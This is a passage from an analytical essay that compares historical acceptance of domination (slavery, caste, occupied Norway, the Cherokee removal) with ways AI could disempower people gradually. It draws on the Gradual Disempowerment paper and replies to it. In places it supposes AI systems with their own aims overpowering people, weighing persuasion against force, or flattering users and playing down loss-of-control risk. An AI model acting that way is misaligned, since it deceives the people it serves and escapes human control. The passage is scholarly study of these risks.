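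Researchers can approximate the baseline by getting some people to stop using a system. In a study that Kanwal and Tran cite, Americans who gave up Facebook before the 2018 elections followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. A similar study could test whether people still want a chatbot's guidance after some months without it. Researchers would have to run it while many people still get their advice elsewhere, because people who give up a chatbot will still hear its opinions if their friends, teachers and newspapers all use it.

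## Where the historical analogy fails

Slaveholders needed field hands, kings needed soldiers, and the British in India needed clerks and taxpayers. Even the weakest of these populations had something their rulers wanted. A government or company with capable enough AI might want much less from the people it rules. This is probably the largest difference between AI and its precedents, and it makes acquiescence more likely, though several smaller differences make it less likely.

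### When rulers stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. It claims that economies, states and cultures currently serve people tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. A government needs workers who pay taxes, soldiers who fight and officials who carry out its orders, and all of them can refuse. If AI did most of this work, governments would have less reason to care what people wanted, even if elections continued as before.

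Each loss could make the others worse. People with less money would have less say in politics, and a government that no longer needed them would do less to protect their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without anyone planning it, and could be effectively irreversible. They also think people easily overlook how much depends on human participation, because no society has ever managed without it.

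Oil states are the nearest precedent for future states that would live on taxes from AI, since they need little tax from their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes this comparison and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens. In 2011, while crowds were bringing down the governments of Tunisia and Egypt, the Saudi king announced about 130 billion dollars of new spending to keep his subjects quiet, even though he did not need their taxes.

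Researchers also disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil did not make them more authoritarian. Oil states still need human soldiers and police, so they are only a partial test of the argument.

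Rulers who needed people's labour did not always treat them well. After the Black Death made labour scarce across Europe, English peasants eventually won higher wages and looser obligations, but lords in much of eastern Europe later tied their peasants more tightly to the land. Labour gave power only to people who could leave or organise, so many of the ruled never had the bargaining position that AI would take away. Those who did have it might become resigned once they could no longer threaten to strike, as Gaventa's miners did after a long run of defeats.

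### Who would hold the power instead?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a long critical reply, accepts that people might stop earning wages but points out that some would still own the companies and machines. It expects power to concentrate among a few owners and officials, and doesn't see how they would then lose it, since they could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen. It guesses that a future in which everyone loses power even though AI systems do what their makers intend is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems that don't do what their makers intend.

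The reply makes a persuasive case that a small group would end up in charge, but rule by a small group that nobody else can check is the kind of domination La Boétie wrote about. If the reply is right, history is a better guide to the rulers' motives, but the people they ruled would have less to bargain with.

Matthew Barnett raised a different objection in a comment on the forum post where Kulveit announced the paper. He wrote that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and that few people now think the aristocracy's decline with the Industrial Revolution was bad. But aristocrats lost power to other human beings and kept the protection of the law. The decline of kings was not painless, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed.

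### Cultures that harm their hosts

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Ideas have always needed human minds to carry them, so a culture that destroyed its carriers also destroyed itself. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand American members in the mid-nineteenth century and now have only a handful. If AI systems could create and spread ideas and also do the work that keeps a society alive, cultures much worse for people might survive. *Cognition spaces* (2026) similarly argues that ideas become less tied to human interests once machines can copy them easily.

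Researchers have begun to test whether ideas can spread among AI systems without people. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), they bred texts to make one language model pass an ideology to the next, and kept the versions that survived two steps. Some of these texts kept most of their content over many steps, but many lost it. Such ideas don't seem to spread easily yet, even when people design them to.

The old limit also did little to prevent domination. Slavery and caste lasted for many centuries because people can work, marry and raise children while others own or despise them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that AI would remove this limit but expects people's choices to impose another. As long as people have money, their choices as customers would decide which culture succeeds, and they would avoid copying those whom AI had visibly harmed. That could limit addictive entertainment, but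 it would work less well against a slanted view of one's own government, because neighbours would see no harm to the people who believe it.

### Teachers who refused

Earlier rulers relied on teachers, priests and officials to spread their message, who sometimes refused. In February 1942 Vidkun Quisling, who headed Norway's government under the German occupation, ordered all teachers to join a new union that would help bring up children as Nazis. Most of the country's roughly 12,000 teachers wrote to refuse. The police arrested about a thousand of them and sent several hundred to forced labour in the Arctic. Perhaps 200,000 parents sent letters of protest, and by the end of the year Quisling had given up the plan and released the teachers. Most of Norway's clergy also resigned their state posts in the spring of 1942.

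A government that taught through chatbots would need far fewer people, which makes acquiescence more likely. Chatbots also refuse some requests, but mostly because a company trained them to, and whoever controls the training can change what they refuse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites reports that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, which serves the government.

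Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. Some human teachers and officials would therefore probably remain for a while, but a ministry that needed only a tenth of its former staff could keep the most loyal. This is speculation, because no government has yet replaced its teachers with AI.

### Talking unheard

Subordinates also need somewhere to talk where their rulers can't hear them. At the end of the 1980s, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informers, but they could not follow most of what 16 million people said. Language models can read far more messages than any police force, and people now confide in chatbots, so the companies that run them have a record of what people say.

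Such surveillance could do more than frighten people. Scott thought people could come to truly accept domination if the authorities watched them so closely that they could never talk to one another. A government that read private messages might have an advantage over the governments that fell in 1989. In Kuran's example of ten people, a slight change in one person's mind brought her and seven others out to protest, and no outsider could have seen it coming. A government that could tell who was wavering might bribe or arrest her before she protested. But most people who know the police are listening would probably be afraid or pretend to accept the government, and their obedience could end quickly if the police lost power.

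Sermons and broadcasts gave everyone the same message, which sometimes backfired. Nazi radio, for example, seems to have reduced denunciations of Jews in tolerant towns. A chatbot could have avoided the subject there. Tailoring messages might help a ruler keep from offending people, though it added very little to persuasion in the large British experiment. A private conversation also can't show people that everyone else is complying, as the greengrocer's sign did. On present evidence, tailoring makes people only slightly more likely to acquiesce, if at all.

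### An order without a ruler

Kings promoted divine right and a ministry ran Nazi propaganda, but possibly nobody would control what AI systems taught people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no single seat of authority, and that its resilience has come from having many parts that fail in different ways. If AI misled people in one country, people elsewhere might still see the mistake and provide an outside example, which people resigned to their domination lack. Jedlička expects differences between countries to last because the United States, the European Union and China govern AI so differently. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming much the same outcome everywhere.

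If AI ruled without a central authority or a doctrine, people would be less likely to sincerely believe in its right to rule. But this may do little to prevent resignation, because an order without a central authority gives rebels nobody to overthrow. Caste shows that domination doesn't need one. No pope or emperor ran it, and its rules differed from village to village, yet it outlasted India's dynasties.

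Competition between AI systems would help most if they made different mistakes. But companies train rival chatbots on much of the same text, and Waight and colleagues found a good deal of Chinese state media in it. Competition also rewards companies for giving customers what they like. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to make the best case against its own view by imagining about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models. Most customers prefer AI that plays down the danger of losing control. A few firms sell truthful systems, but other people take the warnings as an attack on their status and ignore them. The scenario is hypothetical, but it fits the high ratings that users of Anthropic's chatbot gave to conversations that flattered them.

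### Correction and ways out

AI can also correct false beliefs. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with the language model GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief in it fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. This is an advantage over Nazi radio, which listeners could not question. But people have to want the correction. The students in Beijing mostly ignored foreign news until somebody paid them to read it.

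Most of the measured effects of AI persuasion fade within months, so a single conversation is less likely to produce lasting acceptance. But a chatbot that people consult every day could keep renewing the effects.

People can still stop using AI, whereas slaves and serfs could not stop working for their masters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the right to stop matters only if people can use it in practice. A hospital may have the legal authority and physical access to switch off a system but keep it running because nobody remembers how to work without it. The remedies are independent backup systems, staff who keep their skills, and tested plans for switching over. Jedlička gives a much older example of a choice that was hard to undo. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies over track width, and every mile built since has made the width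 more expensive to change.

Some groups opt out of much modern technology for generations. The Amish have done so while growing from about 5,000 people in 1900 to around 400,000 today. But they depend on other Americans to tolerate them, and it took a Supreme Court decision in 1972 to stop Wisconsin from forcing their children to attend high school. Being able to opt out makes people less likely to acquiesce to domination by AI for now, but this helps a person choosing a chatbot more than a country whose hospitals depend on AI.

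### Speed

Custom usually took a generation or more to make people accept domination, whereas AI systems could change what people believe much faster. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that AI can produce and test ideas so quickly that societies will have no time to build up defences. But speed may also help people resist, because many would remember how things were before, unlike La Boétie's second generation, which had known only subjection.

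Jedlička's main objection to gradual scenarios is that they treat people as onlookers. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He thinks the direct effects were often short-lived. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged the Swing Riots more effective, concluding that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI after a strike in 2023. Jedlička expects more such resistance, and imagines a conflict between people who live off the AI economy and people it has displaced.

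These examples are good evidence that people fight when they lose wages to machines. They are weaker evidence that people would resist machines that influence their beliefs, because people seldom riot against advice they find useful. The workers who resisted could also see what they were losing, while people whose beliefs are being influenced may not notice.

Nobody knows yet whether speed will favour acceptance or resistance, and AI may make it harder to find out. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* that researchers now measure culture with the same kind of models that are changing it. Researchers can describe a culture more precisely than before but are worse at predicting how it will change.

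### Would AI need anyone's acceptance?

If AI did the work and the fighting, the people who controlled it, or AI systems with aims of their own, might not care what anyone else believed. The historian Patrick Wolfe argued that colonisers who want people's labour have to keep them, while settlers who want their land try to get rid of them. American settlers wanted the land of the Cherokee in the Southeast, and in 1838 the army forced about 16,000 Cherokee to move west. By a common estimate, 4,000 died. The government relied on a treaty that only a small minority of the Cherokee supported, and did not wait to win over the rest.

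Persuasion can be cheaper than force. Carl Schurz, who as interior secretary supported Pratt's school at Carlisle, calculated that it cost nearly a million dollars to kill one Native American in war and 1,200 dollars to give a child eight years of schooling. An AI system or its owners might make a similar calculation while people could still resist. Once people couldn't, their acceptance would be of little use to a ruler that didn't want their labour. Such a ruler might not want their admiration either, though the slaveholders Genovese described wanted gratitude.

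Acceptance would therefore matter mainly before the point of no return, and even then only if AI could not simply overpower everyone.

### Domination that nobody recorded

The historical record may also understate how often people accept domination. Historians recognise domination most easily where somebody left a record of objecting to it. American slavery had runaways, abolitionists and former slaves who wrote memoirs, and colonial rule had independence movements. If a system had persuaded everyone, nobody would have left a complaint, and historians might describe it as a custom. Cases of resistance are therefore probably over-represented, which would make rulers look less persuasive than they were.

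Ancient slavery may come close to such a case. It lasted for centuries, but hardly any surviving text attacks it as an institution. Aristotle mentions people who thought slavery was contrary to nature, but he doesn't name them, and historians know of them largely because he disagreed. The first surviving outright attack is usually said to be a sermon by Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century CE bishop. Slaves left very little writing, so historians can't tell whether they objected to slavery itself or only to their own enslavement.

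The records are also biased in the opposite direction, because masters, officials and priests wrote most of them and had reasons to describe their subordinates as content. Nobody knows which bias is larger. We can't correct for missing complaints by assuming that every quiet society is dominated, because a researcher could then find power anywhere, as Polsby objected.

Sahoo thinks AI could create the same problem in the present. People notice when they lose their jobs or when their votes stop counting, but a change in culture also changes what they want, so they may never feel that they have lost anything. He therefore proposes an index that doesn't depend on anyone complaining:

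C-HII = w_p π_p + w_s π_s + w_r π_r + w_d π_d

π_p is the share of widely consumed works created mainly by people, π_s is the share of distribution decisions made by people, and π_r measures how much people deal with one another instead of with AI. π_d measures how diverse AI-made and AI-selected culture is compared with human culture. The weights w add up to 1, and citizens' assemblies would help set them.

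The index could show a society handing its culture over to AI before anybody objected. But it measures only whether people or machines produce the culture, and people can dominate one another without machines. The Soviet Union of 1950 would have had a perfect score on the first three measures, because people wrote every newspaper and censored every book.
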